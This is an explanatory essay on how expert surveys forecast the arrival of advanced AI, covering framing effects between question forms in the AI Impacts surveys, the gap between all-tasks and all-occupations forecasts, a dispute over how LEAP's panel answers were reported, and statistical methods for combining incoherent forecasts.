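# Inconsistent expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive: how to elicit, combine and use them

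## What it means for a forecast of AI's arrival to be incoherent

Expert surveys are a main source of forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do all the work that people do. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round. The 2023 round had the most participants, 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals.

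In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform human workers at every task. It used two forms of the question and randomly assigned one to each respondent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents who saw one form gave even odds of this happening within 17 years, or by 2040, while those who saw the other gave even odds within 34 years, or by 2057.

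The two forms ask for the same information, so the difference between their answers is a framing effect, meaning that it comes from the wording or format of the question. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. Here, the two answers cannot both be right as statements of a single opinion. A credence is how confident a person is that something is true, written as a percentage or a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability, and incoherent otherwise. "Even odds by 2040" and "even odds only by 2057" are incoherent as a pair, although either is coherent alone.

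### The arrival curve

An expert's opinion about when something will happen usually spreads over many years, so it is natural to draw it as a curve, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. The height of the curve at any year is the expert's credence that the event will have happened by then. This is the arrival curve, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that ESPAI's timing results usually appear in this form. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. It does not have to reach 100%, since an expert may think the event will never happen.

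If T is the arrival date, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). Forecasters answer one form of question by giving F(t) for a fixed date t, and the other by giving the date t at which F(t) reaches a fixed probability.

- A **fixed-years question** supplies the year and asks for the probability. It reads the curve vertically: start at a year on the bottom axis, go up to the curve, and report the height. For the question about every task, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the dates as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.
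- A **fixed-probabilities question** supplies the probability and asks for the year. It reads the curve horizontally: start at, say, 50% on the side axis, go across to the curve, and drop down to the date. The survey used 10%, 50% and 90%.

Suppose a researcher thinks the chance that advanced AI will arrive is 25% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40. She should say 50% if asked for the chance within 20 years, and 20 years if asked how long until the chance reaches 50%. Both answers give the same point on the curve of her probabilities over time. Other questions may ask for other points, but as long as she has one belief, all her answers must lie on that curve.

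The survey's two answers fail this test. A curve that reaches 50% after 17 years must be at 50% or higher after 20, while one that reaches 50% only after 34 years must still be below 50% at that point. For any date between 2040 and 2057, one form of the question gives a forecast that the machines will probably have arrived, and the other gives a forecast that they probably will not have.

Nobody in the fixed-years group named a year by which the event had a 50% chance, so the figure of 34 has to come from fitted curves. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged everyone's curves. Comparing these curves avoids a false difference that raw averages can create. If one person is certain that the event comes in exactly 10 years and another is certain that it comes in exactly 100, the average of their dates is 55 years, but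 the average of their probabilities reaches 50% after 10. Comparing those two averages would suggest a huge "framing effect" even though both people had been perfectly consistent.

Adamczewski points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. But the fitting seems unlikely to explain a doubling, because the 34-year mark falls between 20 and 40 years, two of the dates for which the fixed-years group gave probabilities directly. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

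### All tasks and all occupations

The event in that question is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The survey defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were also instructed, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Hairdressing would therefore count as accomplished if a machine could cut hair better and more cheaply than any barber, even if every customer still went to the barber.

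AI Impacts asked other respondents a related question about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. The survey requires only that such "machines could be built" for each occupation, not that anyone has built them. The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility apply here too.

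High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seems to guarantee full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every occupation. If one event guarantees another, a coherent forecast must make the second at least as probable as the first, so the FAOL curve should never lie below the HLMI curve. In the researchers' answers it lies far below, and FAOL reaches a 50% probability decades after HLMI does.

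This is a weaker case of incoherence than the clash between the two question forms, because it depends on how respondents understood "task" and "occupation", whereas the answers to the two forms cannot fit on a single probability curve. Grace and colleagues allow that people may see the two events as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. They also note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the FAOL question came after several questions about particular jobs.

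### Four things that are easy to confuse

AI experts may contradict themselves, but the survey does not quite show that they do. The claim could also mean at least four different things.

A forecaster is incoherent in the strict sense when she contradicts herself, for example by saying in the morning that HLMI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2043 and in the afternoon that it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. ESPAI could not detect such contradictions between its two question forms, because each respondent saw only one form throughout, to reduce confusion, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

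A cruder mistake was detectable in the survey. In 2023, about 200 respondents gave at least one set of answers in which the probability fell over time, such as 40% within ten years and 30% within twenty. Grace and colleagues excluded those sets, 555 of the 17,793 collected. Even these answers may not reflect contradictory beliefs, because some of the same people seem to have misread the question. On other questions, their probabilities for three dates added up to exactly 100%, as if they had been asked to divide 100 points among the dates.

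The 17 and the 34 are incompatible answers from two randomly assigned groups. The fixed-probabilities group had 875 people and the fixed-years group had 837. Because assignment was random, the mix of optimists and pessimists should be nearly the same in both. If every researcher had a definite arrival curve in mind and reported it accurately, the two average curves would match apart from sampling noise. They don't, so at least some respondents would have given an answer incompatible with their actual one if they had received the other form.

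The data don't show who those people are or how many there are, because the averages could be the same whether everyone's answers shifted modestly or a third of them shifted a lot. Perhaps few people would contradict themselves if they saw both forms side by side, since someone who has just answered "17 years" can easily make the next answer fit.

Experts can disagree with each other without any of them being incoherent. If one expert's curve crosses 50% in 2030 and another's in 2100, both curves can be coherent, though at most one is close to the truth. Respondents to ESPAI disagree a great deal, perhaps more than they realise, since 44% of those asked thought that their views on the timing of HLMI differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's. But this disagreement cannot create the gap between answers to the different forms of the question, because the average of many coherent curves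 is also coherent, and splitting respondents at random puts about the same disagreement into each half.

An expert might think the chance of HLMI by 2043 is between 20% and 60% and have no more precise estimate. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence, a state of belief represented by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. The questionnaire asks for a single number, and the form of the question may well influence which one she gives. If she types 40%, her answer looks the same in the ESPAI data as that of a colleague who firmly believes 40%. Respondents left few hints of such imprecision, and the data cleaning removed some of them. For example, where somebody typed "<20", AI Impacts recorded 20.

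### Why coherence matters

Someone who gives HLMI by 2050 a 50% chance under one question and 35% under another should be willing to buy a bet that pays $1 if it arrives by then for 50 cents and sell the same bet for 35 cents, losing 15 cents whether or not it does. Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate than they could be. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. Both arguments apply to a single forecaster rather than a group of survey respondents, but they would apply to a government office that adopted both survey answers as its own.

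### How far apart forecasts stand now

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by much more than 17 years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore closer to 40%. AGI here means a commercial system that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,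 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. That is a narrower achievement than LEAP's AGI, so the dates are not directly comparable. But the group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, while the median LEAP expert, even assuming that AGI comes this century, gave only a 25% chance by 2039. Much of that gap must come from disagreement or from news in the six months between the forecasts.

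### What to do with the answers

There are four main views about how to handle expert forecasts that clash in the way ESPAI's do.

- **Average them.** Put the answers from both question forms into one curve, as AI Impacts does, in the hope that the errors of each form partly cancel.
- **Correct them.** Treat the answers as distorted readings of what experts believe, and adjust them as little as possible until they obey the rules of probability.
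- **Accept ranges.** If experts have no exact number in mind, stop demanding one and let them say "between 20% and 60%".
- **Interview experts more carefully.** Blame the quick questionnaire, and have a trained interviewer take each expert through the evidence and point out contradictions before anyone writes down a number.

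## How far AI researchers' answers shift with the question

AI Impacts recruits people by their publications and randomly assigns the questions they see. This makes the gap between the two forms of the HLMI question harder to dismiss than if it came from a few dozen volunteers who had chosen their own questions.

For the 2016 and 2022 rounds, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). There were 352 participants in 2016 and 738 in 2022. For 2023, AI Impacts widened the pool to six venues and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 authors. About 1,600 of the addresses failed, and 15% of the remaining authors answered at least one question. AI Impacts offered everyone $50, based on a pilot that compared reply rates with and without payment. The 2024 round used almost the same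 questions.

The 15% response rate could bias the survey's results. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Those who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and because they tend to expect HLMI earlier, their underrepresentation probably makes the survey's dates a little too late. This bias can't explain differences between question forms, because the software assigned the forms at random to people who had already opened the survey. Few people dropped out after seeing their questions. According to AI Impacts, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

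To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts asked some people the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. It received 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

### What the researchers typed

Adamczewski gives the median answers for 2023 as people entered them, before any curve fitting.

| Event | Fixed-probabilities question: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed-years question: chance within each period |
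|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The doubling already appears in the HLMI row. People who supplied years put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. People who supplied probabilities gave it a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. For 2043, twenty years after the survey, the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance and the second gave it 30%.

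Medians summarize these answers better than means because a few respondents entered enormous numbers of years. The mean number of years until FAOL becomes 50% likely is about 784,000.

Answers differ more among individual researchers than between the groups given the two forms of the question. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 50%, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. When it asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% ran from 4% to 75%. Knowing which form a researcher received would therefore not help much in guessing their answer. But the form greatly affects the summary figure, which is what most readers see.

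In the 2023 survey, the two forms of the question gave HLMI forecasts 17 years apart, which is more than the combined forecast moved in a year of AI news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, governments began to discuss regulating AI, and the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The news still moved answers to both forms. As Grace and colleagues point out, even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that both forms together had produced in 2022.

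The effect also appears in questions about much more ordinary things than HLMI. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply than a person. In the fixed-years group, the median chance given for 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier, so the first group's typical answer would have been unusually cautious in the second.

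Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reported in 2017 that workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had shown the same pattern as AI researchers on most of the questions when her team tried them out. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on something specific to the field, such as a habit of thinking in product cycles.

For FAOL, the effect is in the same direction as for HLMI, but its size is harder to estimate. The fixed-years question stopped at 50 years, when the median answer was still only 10%, so most of that group never said when they thought the chance would reach 50%. The fixed-probabilities group put 10% at 40 years and 50% at 70. A straight line between those points gives about 23% at 50 years, more than double the other group's answer.

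A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which falls between the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI, is not much help for measuring these gaps. AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI. If their dates differ from those in the 2016 round, the cause could be the new wording or the three years between the surveys, and we can't tell which from the two surveys alone.

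### The wrong order for tasks and occupations

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is several times larger than the difference between the two question forms. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%, according to Grace and colleagues:

| Survey | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
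| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

HLMI seems to guarantee FAOL, so the FAOL date should be no later than the HLMI date, but in all three surveys it is more than sixty years later. A large gap in the other direction would make sense, because machines might master every existing occupation and still fail at some task that nobody does for a living.

The exact figure of 69 years is less reliable than the direction of the difference. As the FAOL row of the first table shows, half of the sample gave answers that stop far short of 50%, so the fitted curves have to extrapolate to reach it. The answers still differ widely without extrapolation. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median date for a 50% chance is 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, a gap of 50 years. In the fixed-years group, the median chance within 20 years is 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. About 85% of the people who gave a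 20-year chance for FAOL put it at 30% or lower.

Researchers have given very late dates for full automation of labour (FAOL) from the start. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers from 2016 of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 for 50% and 200 for 90%. When AI Impacts first published results from the 2022 survey, it had not yet analysed the FAOL answers, and it warned that the figure for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would probably be lower than an estimate that included them.

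Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but someone who learned about the survey from those articles would probably not know that the same researchers, when asked about jobs, gave a date in the next century.

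In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took the two dates at face value and asked what the years between them would look like. For two generations or more, AI would be able to do everything better than people, including AI research, yet some occupation would still be beyond it. It seems likely that hardly any respondents had this picture in mind, because hardly any had to think about both dates at once, though a few may expect it.

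### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the data allow some tests of the differences they noticed between the questions.

AI Impacts told respondents to assume no major disruption to science when it asked about HLMI, but not when it asked about FAOL. People answering about FAOL could therefore allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research, which would make their dates later. This could help explain why the FAOL dates are later than the HLMI dates, but respondents would have had to expect a lot of disruption to account for the gap.

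Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that a major disruption would prevent it entirely. Then the chance of FAOL within 20 years should equal the chance of HLMI without a disruption, multiplied by the chance that no disruption happens. In the fixed-years group, the average answers were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. The chance of no disruption would then be 12.3 divided by 34.7, or about 35%, leaving a 65% chance of a catastrophe big enough to stop AI progress within 20 years. The 10-year answers (18.3% and 6.0%) imply a 67% chance of one within a decade, and the median answers imply about 93% within 20 years. If a disruption would only delay HLMI, its chance would have to be higher than these figures. Some researchers may well be that pessimistic, but it is very hard to believe that the average one is. The missing sentence probably accounts for a few years of the gap at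 most.

The order of the questions looks more promising. Before asking anyone for a date for all occupations (FAOL), AI Impacts asked them when four occupations would be fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. It then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable, and to say when that would happen.

Someone who has just named a hard case, such as kindergarten teacher, and given it a 50% chance of automation by 2100 can hardly go on to give all occupations a 50% chance by 2050. Nobody asked the HLMI group to look for the hardest task, so although "every task" includes it, they may have answered with typical tasks in mind.

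If this is right, the job questions could have either improved the answers or biased them. A claim about all occupations is false if even one cannot yet be automated, so a careful forecaster should think about the hardest one, and the later date might be the more considered of the two. Alternatively, people may have focused too much on one vivid example and forgotten that AI able to do nearly everything else might help to solve the remaining problem.

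Respondents seem to have distinguished between occupations, expecting truck drivers and retail salespeople to become automatable much sooner than surgeons and AI researchers. All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Compared with 2016, the date for AI researchers was earlier, but the other three were later. Respondents also found the question about AI researchers, their own occupation, unusually hard or unwelcome. About 10% of those who saw the version that asked for years skipped it, the highest rate for any normal question in the survey.

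The remaining possibility is that the words "task" and "occupation" make people think of different kinds of work. A task might suggest something short with a clear end, like folding laundry or fixing a bug. An occupation also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking the blame when things go wrong. Under the definition these are all tasks too, but someone who reads it quickly might leave them out.

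Adamczewski found that forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, while forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) show no such split. The split would arise if some respondents took "all occupations" to include a few that machines will never do, and others did not. It could also reflect disagreement about AI itself.

Another question in the 2023 survey suggests that asking about occupations is not enough by itself to produce very late dates. AI Impacts asked 282 people to assume that HLMI exists, and then to give the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within thirty years. The median answer was 60%. Such machines would meet the definition of FAOL. So when researchers start from HLMI and think forward, they mostly expect machines to surpass humans at all professions within about thirty years,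 and the 69-year wait between HLMI and FAOL disappears. The very late dates may come from working upwards from particular jobs.

AI Impacts also made an estimate without asking researchers for a date. It asked them how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they started working in it, then extended the trend at the same pace. The median projection reached human level after 19 years, which is close to the HLMI forecast of 24 years and far below the 93 years for FAOL. A single area should be easier to bring to human level than all areas together, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who answer about HLMI may be thinking of progress in their own research.

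The questions about particular jobs seem to be the most likely main cause, with different readings of "task" adding to the effect. The ESPAI data can't separate the two causes, because everyone who answered about FAOL had answered the job questions first. AI Impacts could test this inexpensively by asking some people about FAOL without the job questions first, and asking others to name the hardest task they can think of before they answer about HLMI. If the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts closed, the order of the questions would be the cause.

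### A share of votes reported as a probability

It is at least clear what kind of number ESPAI respondents are giving. In November 2025, an argument began over another survey where even this was unclear.

The survey was the first report from LEAP, the expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question described three scenarios for AI's development by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person roughly eight hours. In the "rapid" one, it could write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

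The experts had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

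Two experts can give the same answer while holding different beliefs. Suppose Anna is sure that AI in 2030 will be brilliant at some things and poor at others, so the panel will split and 23% will choose "rapid". Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that every panelist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise none will. If both report the share they expect on average, both answer 23%. But Anna thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most popular choice, while Ben thinks the chance is 23%. The published wording describes Ben's view correctly but not Anna's.

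The average expected share is the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose that scenario. It equals the probability of the scenario only if the panelists will all agree about what happened. Even Ben might not answer 23%, because the question did not say what kind of prediction to give. If he took it to mean the most likely share, he would answer zero.

A member of the panel had cited the results to Yarrow as experts' probabilities, but later admitted to having misunderstood the question they had answered.

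One of the report's authors, in a reply that was not an official position of the institute, defended using a vote of the panel to settle the question. Nobody can look up in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", so without an agreed way to decide the answer, there is no way to score the forecasts or reward the accurate ones. The author also cited earlier research on using a group's later opinions to settle questions of this kind. A reader of the post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, by the blogger titotal, suggested another advantage, which is that people may be more candid about what others will say than about their own views.

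These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't make the answers probabilities. The author at first maintained that the results could still be given as the chance that reality "best matches" a scenario. After an exchange with titotal, the institute changed the report and the announcement. By early December 2025, the wording in both was that the average expert expected 23% of LEAP panelists to say the rapid scenario was the closest match.

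Yarrow also objected that even the slowest scenario included a good deal of progress, which might have led people to expect more from AI than they otherwise would. The report's author replied that people who expected slower progress could still choose that scenario as "best matching", that every extra scenario makes a survey longer and the answers more careless, and that other LEAP questions allow for very little progress. Some people had even told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened.

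Benjamin Tereick, a grantmaker who had recommended funding for the institute, added that the answers were reassuring. He argued that if experts had thought the slow scenario absurdly ambitious, surely more than 28% of the expected votes would have gone to it. Yarrow replied that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from one version of it. If AI Impacts had asked only about HLMI, it would have had no hint that asking about occupations would add 69 years to the forecast.

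Yarrow is right about this, and the report's author agreed that framing always matters and said that LEAP was running its own tests of it. But the two objections call for different remedies. To find out whether the slow scenario pulled people's answers upwards, the Forecasting Research Institute would have to give another version to a random part of the panel. It can get a probability just by asking for one, as it did in its AGI question of spring 2026. That question keeps the panel as judge but asks for the chance that more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists, so Anna and Ben would now give different answers.

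## First view: average across the question forms

The simplest way to handle the differing answers from the two question forms is to average them, as AI Impacts does. Each form probably distorts answers in its own way. People asked for a year might imagine smooth progress and forget the delays, while people asked for a probability might start from a low number that seems cautious and stay near it. Grace and colleagues do not know whether either form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. If one form makes the dates too early and the other makes them too late, averaging partly cancels the errors.

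Averaging has something going for it even if they don't. The two groups' median answers gave HLMI a 50% and a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years. Suppose a forecaster can't tell which answer to trust and tosses a coin. If HLMI arrives within the 20 years, her Brier score will be 0.25 or 0.49, which averages 0.37. Had she said 40%, she would have scored 0.36, and lower is better. If HLMI does not arrive in time, the coin toss gives her 0.25 or 0.09, an average of 0.17, and 40% gives her 0.16. She gains 0.01 either way. For any two forecasts a and b, and an outcome x of 1 or 0:

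((a + b)/2 − x)² = ½(a − x)² + ½(b − x)² − ((a − b)/2)²

The last term is the gain from averaging, and it grows as the forecasts move apart.

This guarantee is modest, because the average still does worse than the better of the two forms, which we may not be able to identify. If both forms make researchers' dates too late, the average will be too late as well. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, but adding respondents only helps cancel individual errors. Doubling the size of the fixed-years group would not reduce the distortion from the fixed-years question.

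### From three numbers to a curve

AI Impacts gets from the typed answers to a forecast in four steps.

1. It cleans the answers. Where somebody wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, for example, AI Impacts entered 100,000,000 years in 2023.
2. It fits a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points.
3. For each future year, it takes the height of everyone's curve and calculates the mean.
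4. It reads the forecast, such as the 2047 date for HLMI, off the resulting average curve.

The respondents never saw any curves. They typed three numbers into boxes, and everything between and beyond those numbers comes from the fitting.

The gamma distribution is a standard curve for waiting times. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

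Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. The fitting software searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the person's three probabilities and the curve's heights at the same dates. Because every gamma curve approaches 100%, the fit can't properly represent someone who sees a real chance that HLMI will never arrive, and can only push that chance into the distant future.

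AI Impacts needs whole curves because the two groups' answers have few points in common. Even the fixed-years questions about the two events have different last dates, 40 years away for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey and that they kept it so the rounds would stay comparable.

The two forms have equal weight because the software sent people to each in equal proportions and the analysis counts every person once, not because a formula sets the weights.

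### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Two forecast curves can have two different averages, depending on whether one averages the probabilities at each year or the years at each probability. The median HLMI answers from 2023 are an example. The fixed-probabilities group's medians give a curve through 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50. The fixed-years group's medians give a curve through 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20 and 50% at 40.

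AI Impacts averages probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling. At 20 years the two curves are at 50% and 30%, so their average is 40%. We can estimate when the average reaches 50% by joining the points on each curve with straight lines. After year 20, the fixed-probabilities curve rises by 40 points in 30 years, or 1.33 points a year, and the fixed-years curve rises by 1 point a year. Their average rises by about 1.17 points a year, so it gains the remaining 10 points in another 8.6 years and reaches 50% after about 28.6 years.

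Averaging years is quicker. The curves reach 50% after 20 and 40 years, and halfway between them is 30.

The answers differ because the fixed-probabilities curve is steeper. When someone averages probabilities, the steeper curve has more influence on the crossing date. The same thing happens in the published results, where the two forms reach 50% after 17 and 34 years. Halfway between them is 25.5 years, but the combined forecast is 24. (It is also earlier than 28.6 because AI Impacts averages individual people's curves, and a minority with very high probabilities lifts the mean above the median.)

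A difference of a year or two is small compared with a gap of 17. But averaging years can fail completely on real survey data because dates, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. One "never", entered as 100,000,000 years, adds 100,000 years to the mean of a thousand people's answers. About 390 people answered the fixed-probabilities question about FAOL, so three such answers would explain nearly all of the mean of 784,000 years. When AI Impacts averages probabilities instead, a "never" counts as a probability of about zero in every year of interest, and Grace and colleagues found that the exact size of the large number they substituted for it made no difference.

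### Three points and a two-parameter curve

Adamczewski examined each of these choices in a reanalysis of the 2023 data, which AI Impacts announced on its blog in December 2024. He first objects that the gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so two of a person's answers determine the curve, and it matches the third only by chance.

The fixed-probabilities medians for FAOL are 40 years for 10%, 70 for 50% and 100 for 90%. Only one gamma curve passes through the first two points, and it doesn't reach 90% until about year 112. The HLMI medians of 5, 20 and 50 years happen to fit a gamma curve more closely. The curve through the first two reaches 90% between years 52 and 53.

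Individual answers can be much harder to fit than medians. Adamczewski found that when no gamma curve came close to all three points, the software tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. Adamczewski estimates that over 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

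He blames the use of squared differences, which treats an error of five percentage points the same near 50% as near 99%. He recommends the log loss, −Σ[p log F + (1 − p) log(1 − F)], where p is the stated probability and F the fitted one. This heavily penalizes a curve that gets close to 0% or 100% where the respondent's answer did not. He also tried several other standard families of curves, and more flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three points exactly.

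None of this moved the average curve much. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were good enough, though he says he still doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the reason is probably that each curve has little weight in the average. Raising one person's curve from 90% to 99.98% is a large change in odds, but it moves the mean of 1,714 curves by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Even if a sixth of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the average would be less than two points too high. The gamma curve can badly misrepresent a particular researcher's forecast, but that is not a good reason to distrust the combined forecast.

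### Mean or median

The choice between the mean and the median matters much more. For each year, Adamczewski takes the median of everyone's probabilities.

In his plots the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it. For the early years, most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pull up the mean. For FAOL within 20 years, the fixed-years group's median is 2% and its mean is 12.3%. By 2500, most people's curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority's are still low, which pulls down the mean. The median curve is therefore steeper and gives a more confident forecast.

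Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one takes it over probabilities or over years. Suppose three people's curves reach 50% in 2035, 2045 and 2090. The median date is 2045. In that year, the first person's probability is at least 50%, the second's is 50% and the third's is at most 50%, so the median probability is also 50%.

He thought this was probably a theorem but had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, by Hora, Fransen, Hawkins and Susel, had already shown it in 2013, under certain conditions. The argument is short. Suppose an odd number of people, 2m + 1, answer.

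- Let F(t) be a person's probability by date t, and T(p) the earliest date at which her probability reaches p. Her curve never falls, so F(t) is at least p exactly when T(p) is no later than t.
- The median probability at t is at least p exactly when at least m + 1 people have F(t) ≥ p.
- The median date for p is no later than t exactly when at least m + 1 people have T(p) ≤ t.
- The people who meet one condition are the people who meet the other. So the median probability at t is at least p exactly when the median date for p is no later than t, and both methods draw the same curve.

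With an even number of people, the usual median is the mean of the two middle answers, so a small discrepancy can reappear. With only two people, the median is the mean, so the earlier example again gives 28.6 and 30 years. With hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are normally so close that the discrepancy is negligible.

That property is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the median gives better forecasts. Adamczewski calls the mean a reasonable option and has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. However, Sarin (2013), in *From the Editor*, reports that Hora and his coauthors argue that the median does work better. The median can also change sharply when a few people change their answers, which matters for FAOL because forecasts for the end of this century cluster near 0% and near 100%. If 51 people out of 100 say 98% and the other 49 say 2%, the median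 is 98%. If two of the 51 switch to 2%, the median drops to 2%, while the mean only moves from 51% to 49%.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

Many statisticians would suggest a third rule, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each person's probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds from the n people, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

The geometric mean of odds gives extreme answers more weight than the ordinary mean does. In Adamczewski's example, one pair of forecasters say 1% and 10%, and another pair say 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary mean is about 5% for both pairs, even though their lower forecasts differ by a factor of ten. The geometric mean of odds is 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

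However, it doesn't work on the ESPAI data. An answer of 0% means odds of zero, and anything multiplied by zero is zero, so one researcher who is certain that HLMI will not arrive by 2043 would make the combined forecast 0%, whatever the others answered. An answer of 100% means infinite odds and would make the combined forecast 100%. If both occur, the result is undefined. These answers are common. At least half of the fixed-years group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years.

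Another problem is that many of the fitted curves come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer can't distinguish them from those values. Computers also store numbers near zero more precisely than numbers near one, so they round a tiny chance of failure to zero but keep an equally tiny chance of success, which unfairly favors the optimists.

An analyst can avoid all this by capping the answers, for instance by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. But then the cap largely decides the result. Suppose that nine people say 50% and one says 0%:

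| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 38.7% |
| 0.1% | 33.4% |
| No cap | 0% |

The ordinary mean is 45%, almost the same as the geometric mean of odds with the 10% cap. Adamczewski found roughly the same match in the real HLMI and FAOL data. Taking the ordinary mean is about equivalent to counting every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%, then taking the geometric mean of odds. He considers this cap very severe, since the fixed-probabilities question asks for the years that go with 10% and 90%.

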